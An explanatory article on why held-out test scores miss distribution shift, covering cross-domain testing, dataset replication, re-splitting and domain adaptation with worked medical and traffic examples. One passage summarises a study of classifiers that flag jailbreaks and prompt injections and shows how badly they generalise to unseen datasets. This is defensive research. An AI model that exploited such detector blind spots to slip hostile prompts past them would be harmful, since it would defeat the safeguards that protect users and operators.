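# Cross-domain testing, domain adaptation and distribution-shift benchmarks: what they add to held-out testing

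## Held-out testing and what it can show

Held-out testing is the standard way to measure how well a machine-learning model performs. Developers set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count how often it answers correctly on the examples they set aside. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice's rise to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, began judging projects by their results on unseen data.

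Held-out test examples come from the same pool as the training examples, so the score measures performance on more data of that kind. The data often change in use, for example when a diagnostic system moves to another hospital, a clinic buys a new camera, or people start writing about new subjects. Accuracy can fall steeply after such a change without any sign of it in the held-out score, and a large body of research studies how to predict and prevent the fall. Judging what that research adds requires knowing fairly exactly what a held-out score measures.

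### Empirical error and expected error

Suppose a hospital has a pool of chest scans, each with a diagnosis of pneumonia or no pneumonia, and engineers split the pool at random into training and test data. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that anything goes on the training data. The score has to come from the test data because a model can do well on its training data by memorising them. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives an extreme case in which a rule must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The training data are a random sample of *n* from 2*n* students. A rule flexible enough to fit any pattern makes no errors on the students in the sample. It can only guess for the rest, who are at least half of the total, so its overall error rate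 is at least a quarter.

Write *f* for the model, *x* for a scan, *y* for the correct diagnosis and ℓ for a loss function, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *empirical error* is the average loss over the *n* test examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

With the 0-or-1 loss this is the share of test scans that the model gets wrong, and accuracy is one minus that share. But the hospital already knows the diagnoses of those *n* patients. It wants to know about the patients still to come, and the quantity that describes them is the *expected error*:

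$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(X),\, Y\big)\big]$$

Here *P* is a probability distribution over pairs of scan and diagnosis, which fixes how often each combination occurs. The expected error is the average loss over pairs drawn from *P*. We can only estimate it from a sample. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* compares it to the average height of a large population, which we cannot observe without measuring everyone.

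### When the estimate is sound

Freiesleben and Zezulka state three conditions under which the empirical error is a valid measure of the expected error:

1. The test data are independent of the model.
2. The test examples are statistically independent draws from one and the same distribution.
3. There are enough of them for the average to settle near its true value.

Test data most clearly lose their independence from the model when test examples leak into the training data. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation, cites the image collection CIFAR-100, where 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered some models' performance by as much as 14% in relative terms.

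A subtler failure comes from using a test set more than once. An engineer who has seen the first model's score uses it when designing the second, so the test data then influence the design. According to statistical theory, test sets should therefore be kept locked away. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt observes that machine-learning researchers did the opposite and put them on the internet. The damage has been smaller than the theory would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public rankings, which competitors could check repeatedly, with final rankings on fresh data in over one hundred Kaggle competitions, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Liao and colleagues caution that most such evidence concerns classification, and that the problem may be worse for tasks with a numerical answer.

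The requirement of independent draws from one distribution is harder to check. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that no direct test of it exists, so in practice it serves as a guideline for collecting data. Two scans of the same patient are not independent, so careful medical studies put all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set. Weather records are not independent either, because each day's weather depends on the day before. The forecasting benchmark WeatherBench therefore splits its data by date and tests on the most recent year.

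### How large a sample

An inequality due to Hoeffding turns "enough examples" into a number. For a single model, fixed before anyone looks at the test data, and a loss between 0 and 1, Seldin gives it in this form:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\big|R(f)-\hat{R}(f)\big| \ge \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right) \le \delta$$

The symbol δ stands for the accepted risk of an unrepresentative sample. With 10,000 test examples and a risk of 5%, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69, dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136. A measured accuracy of 90% therefore puts the true accuracy between about 88.6% and 91.4%, with 95% confidence. This margin of error does not depend on the model's size or design.

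The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The margin grows slowly with the number of models compared. For *M* models, all fixed in advance, 2*M* replaces the 2 in the formula, so a thousand models tested on the same 10,000 examples have a margin of 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a single model.

All of this holds only for the distribution that produced the test set. Seldin states that the bounds are invalid if the new data come from a different distribution, for example if a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is applied to Twitter. Collecting more data from the original distribution does not help. A million test scans from one hospital would be enough to estimate accuracy there to within 0.14 percentage points, but accuracy at another hospital would be as uncertain as before.

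### Source, test, target and deployment

It helps to have separate names for distributions that everyday talk about "the data" runs together.

- The **source distribution** is the one that produced the training data: scans from hospital 1 in 2024, for instance.
- The **test distribution** produced the examples in a given test set. In held-out testing it is the source distribution again, because both sets come from the same pool.
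- The **target distribution** is the one about which somebody makes a claim of performance. "This model detects pneumonia in British hospitals" has all scans in British hospitals as its target.
- The **deployment distribution** consists of the inputs and correct answers that the system meets in use, such as next winter's patients at hospital 2. It is the target whenever the claim is about use.

A **domain** is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a camera, a country or a year. The **support** of a distribution is the set of inputs that have a non-zero chance of occurring under it. If hospital 1 scans only adults, children's scans lie outside its support, and no amount of training data from hospital 1 can determine the correct answers for them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this with two imagined worlds that have the same correct answers within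 the training domain's support and opposite answers outside it. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a method that uses only those data produces the same model in both, and that model must be wrong outside the support in at least one of them.

Liao and colleagues, borrowing from measurement theory, draw the same distinction between the ways an evaluation can go wrong. *Internal validity* concerns a single dataset and its scoring rule, and includes the three conditions above. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds beyond the original dataset. A test can have internal validity without external validity. Accuracy fell even when researchers collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a large image benchmark, by the original method, although the models kept their ranking.

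Zhao writes the gap as an extra term. With *P* for the source and *Q* for the deployment distribution,

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

Held-out testing estimates the first term on the right. It gives no information about the second, which is the loss in performance caused by the change of distribution and can differ between models.

### Two classifiers and three hospitals

In an invented example, one of the scanners at hospital 1 leaves a small mark in the corner of its images, and staff tend to send the sickest patients to that scanner, so the mark matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases. Hospital 2 has a scanner of the same make but assigns patients to it regardless of their condition, and there the mark matches the diagnosis in 50% of cases. Classifier A answers "pneumonia" whenever the mark is present and does not use the lung. Classifier B uses the lung and is right 85% of the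 time at both hospitals.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (mark) | 90% | 50% |
| Classifier B (lung) | 85% | 85% |

Engineers at hospital 1 run a held-out test on 10,000 scans. A scores about 90% and B about 85%. The margin for two classifiers on one test set is 1.5 points either way, so chance does not explain the difference, and the engineers choose A. They have made no technical mistake, since all three conditions hold and A is the better classifier for hospital 1's patients as long as the staff keep their habit. In Zhao's terms, A has an expected error of 10% at the source, hospital 1, and 50% at hospital 2. B has an expected error of 15% at both. If the system is to serve both hospitals, A is the better choice only when more than seven-eighths of the patients come from hospital 1.

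Testing at another hospital can reveal the fault only if that hospital assigns patients to scanners differently. Suppose the engineers test A at a third hospital, in a different city and with different patients and doctors, where staff also send the sickest patients to the scanner that leaves the mark. A scores 90% there too, and the external test misses the fault because the link between the mark and severe illness is the same there.

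Something close to this happens with real equipment. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined photoacoustic imaging, which uses laser pulses and ultrasound, and found that individual machines of the same model leave distinct traces in their images. Even after the researchers corrected the visible artefacts, a network could identify without error which of two machines had produced an image. They then trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease on data in which they varied the correlation between machine and diagnosis. A classifier trained on moderately correlated data did well on test sets that kept or strengthened the correlation, but got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed. One trained on uncorrelated data performed about equally well on all the test sets. When the correlation in the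 training data was complete, the predictions depended only on the machine. Because the researchers set the correlations themselves, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary medical datasets.

### Kinds of shift

**Distribution shift** is any difference between the source distribution and the distribution on which somebody tests or uses the model. Researchers sort shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

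| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The correct answer for each input | The new hospital has older patients, but any given scan would get the same diagnosis |
| Label shift | How often each class occurs | What the inputs within each class look like | Pneumonia is commoner in winter, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same |
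| Concept shift | The relation between an input and its correct answer | Nothing in particular | A new guideline counts a faint shadow as pneumonia where the old one did not |

The categories can overlap, and which one applies depends partly on what counts as the input. Suppose the state of the lung determines the diagnosis. If the input is the complete scan, including both lung and mark, the same scan has the same correct diagnosis at hospitals 1 and 2. Only the frequency of the lung-mark combinations differs, so the change is a covariate shift. But classifier A uses only the mark, whose agreement with the diagnosis has fallen from 90% to chance level. If the mark is the input, the change is a concept shift. The category matters because each kind of shift calls for a different correction, which fails if the part assumed to stay the same changes. Zhao says the most common mistake in this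 area is to name the shift without asking whether that assumption is plausible.

Several things can also shift at once. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it; guessing gets 0.5. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

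Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, so much of the higher figure could be reached without looking for signs of pneumonia. A network could also identify the hospital system from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. To check whether this explained the higher figure, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. Held-out performance was better with a tenfold difference in prevalence between the systems than with an even division, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the AUC of 0.815 there is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), and models trained on a single system showed no significant drop there. Still, the comparison of training sets is good evidence that pooling hospitals does not solve the problem,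 because a held-out test on pooled data measures performance only for the hospitals in the pool, in the proportions in which they were combined.

Researchers have responded in three ways. They test the model on data from other domains, as the engineers at hospital 1 could have done by sending both classifiers to hospital 2. They adapt the model to a known target domain using data from that domain, often without diagnoses attached. They also build benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed scoring rule, and deliberately make the test distribution different from the source distribution.

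## Testing a model on data from another domain

To test a model outside its source distribution, researchers need labeled examples from a different distribution. They can test on a dataset that other people built for the same task, which medical researchers call external validation. They can collect a new test set by following the procedure used for the original. Or they can re-split their existing dataset so that the training and test parts differ by design.

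### Borrowing an existing dataset

By 2011 researchers in object recognition had a dozen popular photo collections, but they rarely trained a classifier on one and tested it on another. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained simple classifiers on each of six collections to find photographs containing a car, then tested each classifier on all six. The table gives the results for four. The score is average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs with a car above those without. A random ranking would get about 5%.

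| Trained on | Tested on SUN09 | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 |

Across all six collections, classifiers scored an average of 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. Comparing scores along a single row can mislead because some collections are harder than others for any classifier. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4% on ImageNet and 11.4% on SUN09, a drop of 46 points. But a classifier trained on SUN09 reached only 28.2% there, so roughly 17 of the 46 points come from having trained on a different collection. On PASCAL, the ImageNet classifier did slightly better than the one trained on PASCAL.

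Torralba and Efros suspected several causes. The collectors favoured different scenes, photographers tend to frame objects in habitual ways, and annotators draw the boundaries of a category differently. Each collection also contains only a small sample of everything that isn't a car. To check this last cause, they kept each collection's own cars in the test and added negative examples from the other collections. They ran a parallel test with people. Performance fell by about 20% for three of the six collections.

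Those classifiers are obsolete, but the same gap appears in the ones developers now use to catch malicious prompts to language models. These prompts include jailbreaks, which are written to make a model break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or document that the model reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The study's classifiers were linear and took as input a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while reading a prompt.

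With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation, which repeats held-out testing with a different fifth of the data set aside each time, and 0.997 on the official held-out sets that some of the datasets provide. Fomin then used leave-one-domain-out testing, treating each dataset as a domain and testing on it after training on all the others. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the chance that a random harmless prompt looks more suspicious than a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Pooling scores from separately trained classifiers can lower an AUC, because their scales may differ slightly, but accuracy on individual datasets fell too. It fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the jayavibhav dataset, though only from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard. Three other language models gave AUC gaps of 8 to 16.5 points.

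Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset, as it could with the scanner mark from hospital 1. An email in the style of the Enron corpus is always harmless. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, and checked whether each feature kept its weight in the classifier when a dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) lost at least half their weight or changed sign when some particular dataset was missing. Those features had helped to predict malice only because of that dataset's composition. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, and other reasonable choices give 14% to 56%.

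Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts caused the gap. Deleting all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, since other features made up for them. The gap also remained, at 12.5 points, on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. So the signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with the signals that mark a prompt as malicious, which would explain why seven standard remedies all failed to close the gap.

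### Collecting a new test set by the old recipe

A borrowed dataset differs from the original in many ways. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to remove every difference. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, by repeating the original creators' steps. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger database, and two of the researchers took the role of the original student annotators. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them with nearly the original instructions.

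Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts. Writing *S* and *S′* for the old and new test sets and *P* and *P′* for the distributions behind them, the rise in error is

$$\hat{R}_{S'} - \hat{R}_{S} = \underbrace{(R_P - \hat{R}_S)}_{\text{reuse of the old test set}} + \underbrace{(R_{P'} - R_P)}_{\text{change of distribution}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}_{S'} - R_{P'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

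With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point either way. There is also good evidence that reuse of the old test images was not the main cause of the lower scores, even though researchers had tuned models on them for almost a decade. If reuse had inflated the scores, the latest models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Instead, models that scored higher on the old test set generally lost less on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede, however, that reuse could have inflated all the scores by the same amount.

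The remaining explanation is the change of distribution, and the researchers found that a small change in how they picked the images had a large effect. Each photograph has a *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that it shows the object. The researchers assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. On the set with the highest selection frequencies, 93% on average, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. On the set with an average of 85%, they scored 3.2 points lower. The main new test set, which was supposed to match the original, had an average of 73%, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it.

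This last result is puzzling because the original photographs had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the new ones should, if anything, have been slightly easier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in the measured frequencies, which came from only about ten workers per photograph. Suppose a photograph from ImageNet and one from the Flickr pool both score 75%. The ImageNet photograph's true frequency is probably higher, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out unclear photographs. The Flickr photograph's is probably lower, because that pool contains many unclear ones. Matching photographs by measured frequency therefore lets harder ones into the new test set.

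Using a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the new test set has the intended mix of selection frequencies, while the rest has the mix of the unfiltered pool. Here *n* is the number of workers per photograph, and α and β describe the pool. If α and β are both 2, the share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty. The researchers then remeasured the real frequencies with forty workers per photograph. The average was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new, so the new ones were harder after all. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained, give or take 1.5.

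After the correction, most of the drop is no longer evidence that the models had failed to learn something general about the original kind of photograph, because the new photographs were harder than anyone had intended. The correction also shows how difficult it is to reproduce a distribution. Careful researchers with the original instructions missed it by several points, even though their own measurements suggested that they had succeeded.

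### Re-splitting one dataset

Re-splitting an existing dataset costs much less than collecting new data. A random split tends to put similar examples in both the training and test parts, which makes the test easy, so researchers look for splits that keep the parts further apart. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared several splits on seven language tasks. One put the longest sentences in the test part. Another, the adversarial split, picked an example at random and put its nearest neighbours in the test part, to approximately maximise the distance between the parts. The paper compared the results with scores on new samples that users would expect the models to handle, such as Xinhua news agency articles for a model trained on *The Wall Street Journal*, or headlines from a later year.

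Random splits understated the error on new samples in all seven tasks, and even the adversarial split did so in four. In one task, the model had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, 71% fewer on adversarial splits and only 45% fewer on text from other books. Random splits could also rank two models in the wrong order. Removing the last layer of a part-of-speech tagger made it perform worse on random splits but better on the new sample.

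The "worst case" split that Søgaard and colleagues used may not be the true worst case. They only approximated the most distant split, because finding it exactly is computationally infeasible, and the most distant split isn't necessarily the one on which a model makes the most errors. Still, there is reason to expect their result, because a re-split only rearranges sentences already in the dataset, and new books contain words and styles that the dataset lacks.

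Liu and Dorr (2024) viewed random splits more favourably in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*. Their task was to divide words into meaningful parts (*avocados* into *avocado* and *s*) in 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. They set aside some words as a final test, either randomly or adversarially, then split the rest into training and development sets in the same two ways. The table gives the average scores of their best model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

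| Final test words | Split of the remaining words | Score in development | Score on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial | Random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Random splits predicted the final score exactly when the final test was random. When it was adversarial, they missed by 15 points, while adversarial splits missed by 8. Random splits also led to better final scores in both cases, presumably because an adversarial split keeps unusual words out of the training data. But Liu and Dorr acknowledge that all the "new" words came from the same dataset as the rest, so the study cannot refute Søgaard and colleagues' finding about text from elsewhere. It does show that neither split is more realistic in itself. Each gives good estimates to the extent that future data will differ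 from the training data in the way the split imitates.

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a software library with 31 methods for splitting a dataset, some of which make the two parts as different as possible and others as similar as possible. One method, which cuts a dataset where its examples are least alike, lowered a model's accuracy by 36.1 points on a question-classification dataset. The same method did not lower accuracy on the film-review dataset SST-2, even though a classifier could tell the two parts apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.995). The parts differed in sentence length, and the model handled short and long sentences about equally well. Larson and Shah warn that having so many methods makes it easy to find a split on which a model looks good or bad, and they advise always reporting results on a random split as well. Shared benchmarks such as WILDS remove this choice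 by fixing the held-out domains in advance.

Choosing the difference for a reason also makes the test less arbitrary. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) re-split about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which is used to test models that predict where a vehicle will go. One version held out the most dangerous scenes, another the scenes with the most distinctive road layouts, and a third the scenes with the most irrelevant road users. The third test also deleted those road users to see whether the predictions changed. The average error in the predicted end point was 11%, 13% and 21% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes with these three splits, compared with less than 1% higher with an ordinary uniform split.

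The road-layout version is the most informative, because the held-out roads were mostly long and straight and so arguably simpler than the rest. A basic model that ignored both the map and other vehicles had a 5% lower error on them. All four models that used the map did worse, one of them by 37%, so the cause was unfamiliar roads rather than harder driving. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also note that a vehicle may meet conditions that the three kinds of shift do not cover. Since every scene came from one dataset, the experiment did not test changes such as a switch to another company's sensors.

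### A case where performance carried over

AI systems sometimes do well when tested in another domain. CORE-Bench measures whether AI agents can reproduce the results of a scientific paper by running its code. The best agents had scored almost perfectly on tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would also succeed in other fields, where researchers organise their code and use software differently. Their new test set, CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), has 19 tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science.

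Nadgir and colleagues ran twelve agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Two solved all 19 tasks, and the lowest score was 16 out of 19 (84.2%). They conclude that near-perfect performance carries over to the new fields. That is reasonable within limits, and the result rules out a collapse of the kind that Torralba and Efros found, but 19 tasks give only an imprecise estimate of performance. Each task is worth more than five percentage points, and the 95% interval for a perfect score reaches down to 83.2%. An agent that can solve 90% of such tasks still has a 14% chance of solving all 19. Testing twelve agents does little to reduce this uncertainty, because they all faced the same tasks.

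The choice of tasks also matters. The researchers started with 30, removed 12, edited eight and added six, and later removed another five. They had good reason, since some tasks had errors that would have made correct work look wrong. But in the last round of checks they looked at tasks that agents had got wrong, and searching for errors among failures can only raise the scores. The new tasks also keep the format of the old ones, so the test supports a claim about other scientific fields with the same kind of task, but provides little evidence about, for example, a paper whose code is incomplete.

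### What follows from a failure and from a pass

Failure in another domain is strong evidence against a general claim. If a developer says that a classifier recognises malicious prompts, but it catches only 43% of the harmful requests in a dataset it was not trained on, as Fomin found with HarmBench, then the claim is false as stated, even if the classifier scores highly on other datasets. Before drawing this conclusion, one has to check that the fault lies with the model. The answers in the new dataset may be wrong, as in some CORE-Bench tasks, or its examples may be harder for any model, as with the new ImageNet photographs. Comparing the model with one trained on the new domain, as the car table allows, helps to show whether the examples are harder.

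Passing a test on a second domain is weaker evidence than failing one. If Fomin had left out only the safeguard dataset, an accuracy of 96.7% would have suggested that the classifier worked on prompts from anywhere. Classifier A also passed at the third hospital because the staff there had the same habit. A pass supports a claim about the target domain only to the extent that the second domain resembles it.

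The test domain also has to resemble the target in ways that affect the model's answers. The two parts of SST-2 looked very different, but the model did equally well on both because their differences did not affect its answers. Good performance in a domain that looks unfamiliar may therefore mean little if the cues the model relies on happen to work there too. To know whether those cues will also work in the target, researchers need to know something about the target. Torralba and Efros faced this problem when they wanted to measure how far each photo collection departs from the visual world. They would have needed a sample of that world for comparison, and the sample would have been another dataset with possible biases of its own.

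## Adapting a model to a target domain

If a model fails in a new domain, its developers can try to fit it to that domain, which is called domain adaptation. They need to know which domain it is and have some data from it. They usually start with labelled source data and add target data, which may be labelled or unlabelled, or may arrive as a stream of inputs while the system is in use. Most research concerns unlabelled target data, because labels are expensive. A hospital can easily export ten thousand scans, but it needs radiologists to label them.

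| Approach | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised domain adaptation | Labelled data | Some labelled data |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled data | Unlabelled data |
| Source-free domain adaptation | Only the trained model | Unlabelled data |
| Test-time adaptation | Only the trained model | Unlabelled inputs, in batches, during use |
| Domain generalization | Labelled data from several domains | Nothing |

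In domain generalization, by contrast, developers train on several domains and hope the model will also work on one they have never seen. Fine-tuning is closer to adaptation. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish fine-tuning, which uses labelled target data, from adaptation, which uses unlabelled data. Other researchers count both as adaptation. In ordinary fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on labelled examples, often to teach it a new task, and no longer need the source data. In adaptation, the task stays the same and the domain changes.

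### Reweighting the source data

Suppose a city uses a model to spot vehicles driving illegally in bus lanes. Its test set has 80% day images and 20% night images. The model classifies 95% of the day images and 60% of the night images correctly, which gives a held-out accuracy of 88%. A second city wants to use the model on 30% day images and 70% night images.

Importance weighting corrects for the difference by counting some source images more than others. Each weight is the frequency of that kind of image in the target divided by its frequency in the source. A day image gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and a night image a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The predicted accuracy in the second city is then

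$$0.8 \times 0.375 \times 95\% \;+\; 0.2 \times 3.5 \times 60\% \;=\; 28.5\% + 42\% \;=\; 70.5\%$$

The general formula, which Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace to work by Shimodaira in 2000, is

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where *P* is the source, *Q* the target, and *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) say how often the input *x* occurs in each. The weight cancels the source frequency and puts the target frequency in its place. The formula is exact under covariate shift. Developers can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a night image costs the model more than nine times as much as one on a day image. Importance weighting can therefore adapt a model, or estimate how an unadapted one will perform.

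In practice, developers have to estimate the weights. Images differ in many ways besides day and night, and if the second city has poorer street lighting, a single weight for "night" is too crude. One way to estimate finer weights is to mix equal numbers of source and target images and train a classifier to tell them apart. Seven out of nine night images in such a mixture come from the target, so the odds are 7 to 2 and the weight is 3.5. This method requires images from the second city but no labels. Kimura and Hino warn that the estimates become much less accurate when the domains are far apart, which is when developers need them most. Much of the existing theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

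Even correct weights make the estimate less precise. If the first city's test set has 1,000 images and only 200 show night, those 200 determine 70% of the result, and the 95% margin of error grows from about 2 points to nearly 5. If only 1% of the images showed night, each would get a weight of 70, and the estimate would depend mostly on ten images.

A common remedy is to damp the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. The square root turns 0.375 and 3.5 into about 0.61 and 1.87, which amounts to training on 57% day and 43% night images. This compromise is more stable but no longer matches either city. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on things the developers do not know, including how severe the shift is and how noisy the data are. It proposes averaging models trained with different powers instead of choosing one.

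Better statistics cannot help if the target contains something that the source lacks. Suppose 10% of the second city's images show fog, 60% night and 30% day, but the first city never has fog. The weight for fog would be 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined. The day and night images contribute 64.5 points of accuracy and the fog images can add anything from 0 to 10, so from the source data we can only conclude that accuracy in the second city is between 64.5% and 74.5%.

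Concept shift does more damage because it doesn't change the images. Suppose there is no fog, but the second city allows taxis in its bus lanes and the first does not. If 10% of the images show a taxi in the lane and the model flags them all, those answers are right in the first city but wrong in the second. The model's true accuracy in the second city is then 60.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 70.5%.

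### A bound on the target error

Importance weighting assumes that the correct answers stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption and asked how badly a classifier trained on the source can do on the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their answer for any classifier *f* in a family *H* is

$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) \;+\; \lambda$$

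*R*<sub>P</sub>(*f*) is the source error, which held-out testing measures.

The middle term is the divergence between the domains. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so developers can estimate this term from unlabelled data. Finding the pair with the largest difference usually takes too much computation, so in practice they train a classifier to tell the two domains apart and use its success as a stand-in.

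The last term, λ, is the best joint error. It is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\big[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)\big]$$

If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both domains, so there is no reason to expect one trained on the source to do well on the target.

The two pneumonia classifiers from hospital 1 illustrate the terms. Classifier A uses the scanner mark and B uses the lung. Suppose they are the only classifiers in the family and make mistakes independently. They disagree on 22% of scans at hospital 1 and 50% at hospital 2, so half the divergence is the difference, 28 points. A's error rates at the two hospitals add up to 60% and B's to 30%, so λ is the lower total, 30%.

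| | Error at hospital 1 | Half the divergence | λ | Upper limit at hospital 2 | True error at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (mark) | 10% | 28% | 30% | 68% | 50% |
| Classifier B (lung) | 15% | 28% | 30% | 73% | 15% |

The bound holds, but using it to choose between the classifiers would select the worse one for hospital 2. Its last two terms are the same for every classifier in the family, so the bound is always lowest for the classifier with the lowest source error.

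The λ in the table also depends on B's 15% error at hospital 2, which nobody can know without diagnoses from that hospital. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target examples to estimate λ could train on those examples and skip the adaptation. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible. That is plausible for reviews, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a frying pan, but it is a judgement about the task that unlabelled reviews cannot confirm.

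Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to combine a large labelled source sample with a small labelled target sample. The best mixture depends on the sample sizes and the distance between the domains. For values resembling their review task, once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, the bound is lowest when the source data are ignored, however many source examples are available. Beyond that point, the error introduced by training on a somewhat different problem outweighs the benefit of the extra examples.

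### Training features that hide the domain

The bound suggests a strategy. If a network converts its inputs into features that look the same in both domains, the divergence between the domains shrinks. Keeping the source error low at the same time makes two of the three terms small. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this into a training method with three connected networks:

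1. A *feature extractor* converts each input into a list of numbers, its features.
2. A *label predictor* uses the features to predict the correct answer. It trains on source examples only, since only those have labels.
3. A *domain classifier* uses the same features to predict whether the input came from the source or the target. It trains on both.

The label predictor and the domain classifier each train to reduce their own errors. The feature extractor trains to help the label predictor and to hinder the domain classifier. Writing *L*<sub>label</sub> and *L*<sub>domain</sub> for their losses, it minimises

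$$L_{\text{label}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{domain}}$$

where α sets how much hiding the domain matters. Ganin and colleagues start α at 0, because the domain classifier's signals are unreliable early on, and raise it gradually to 1.

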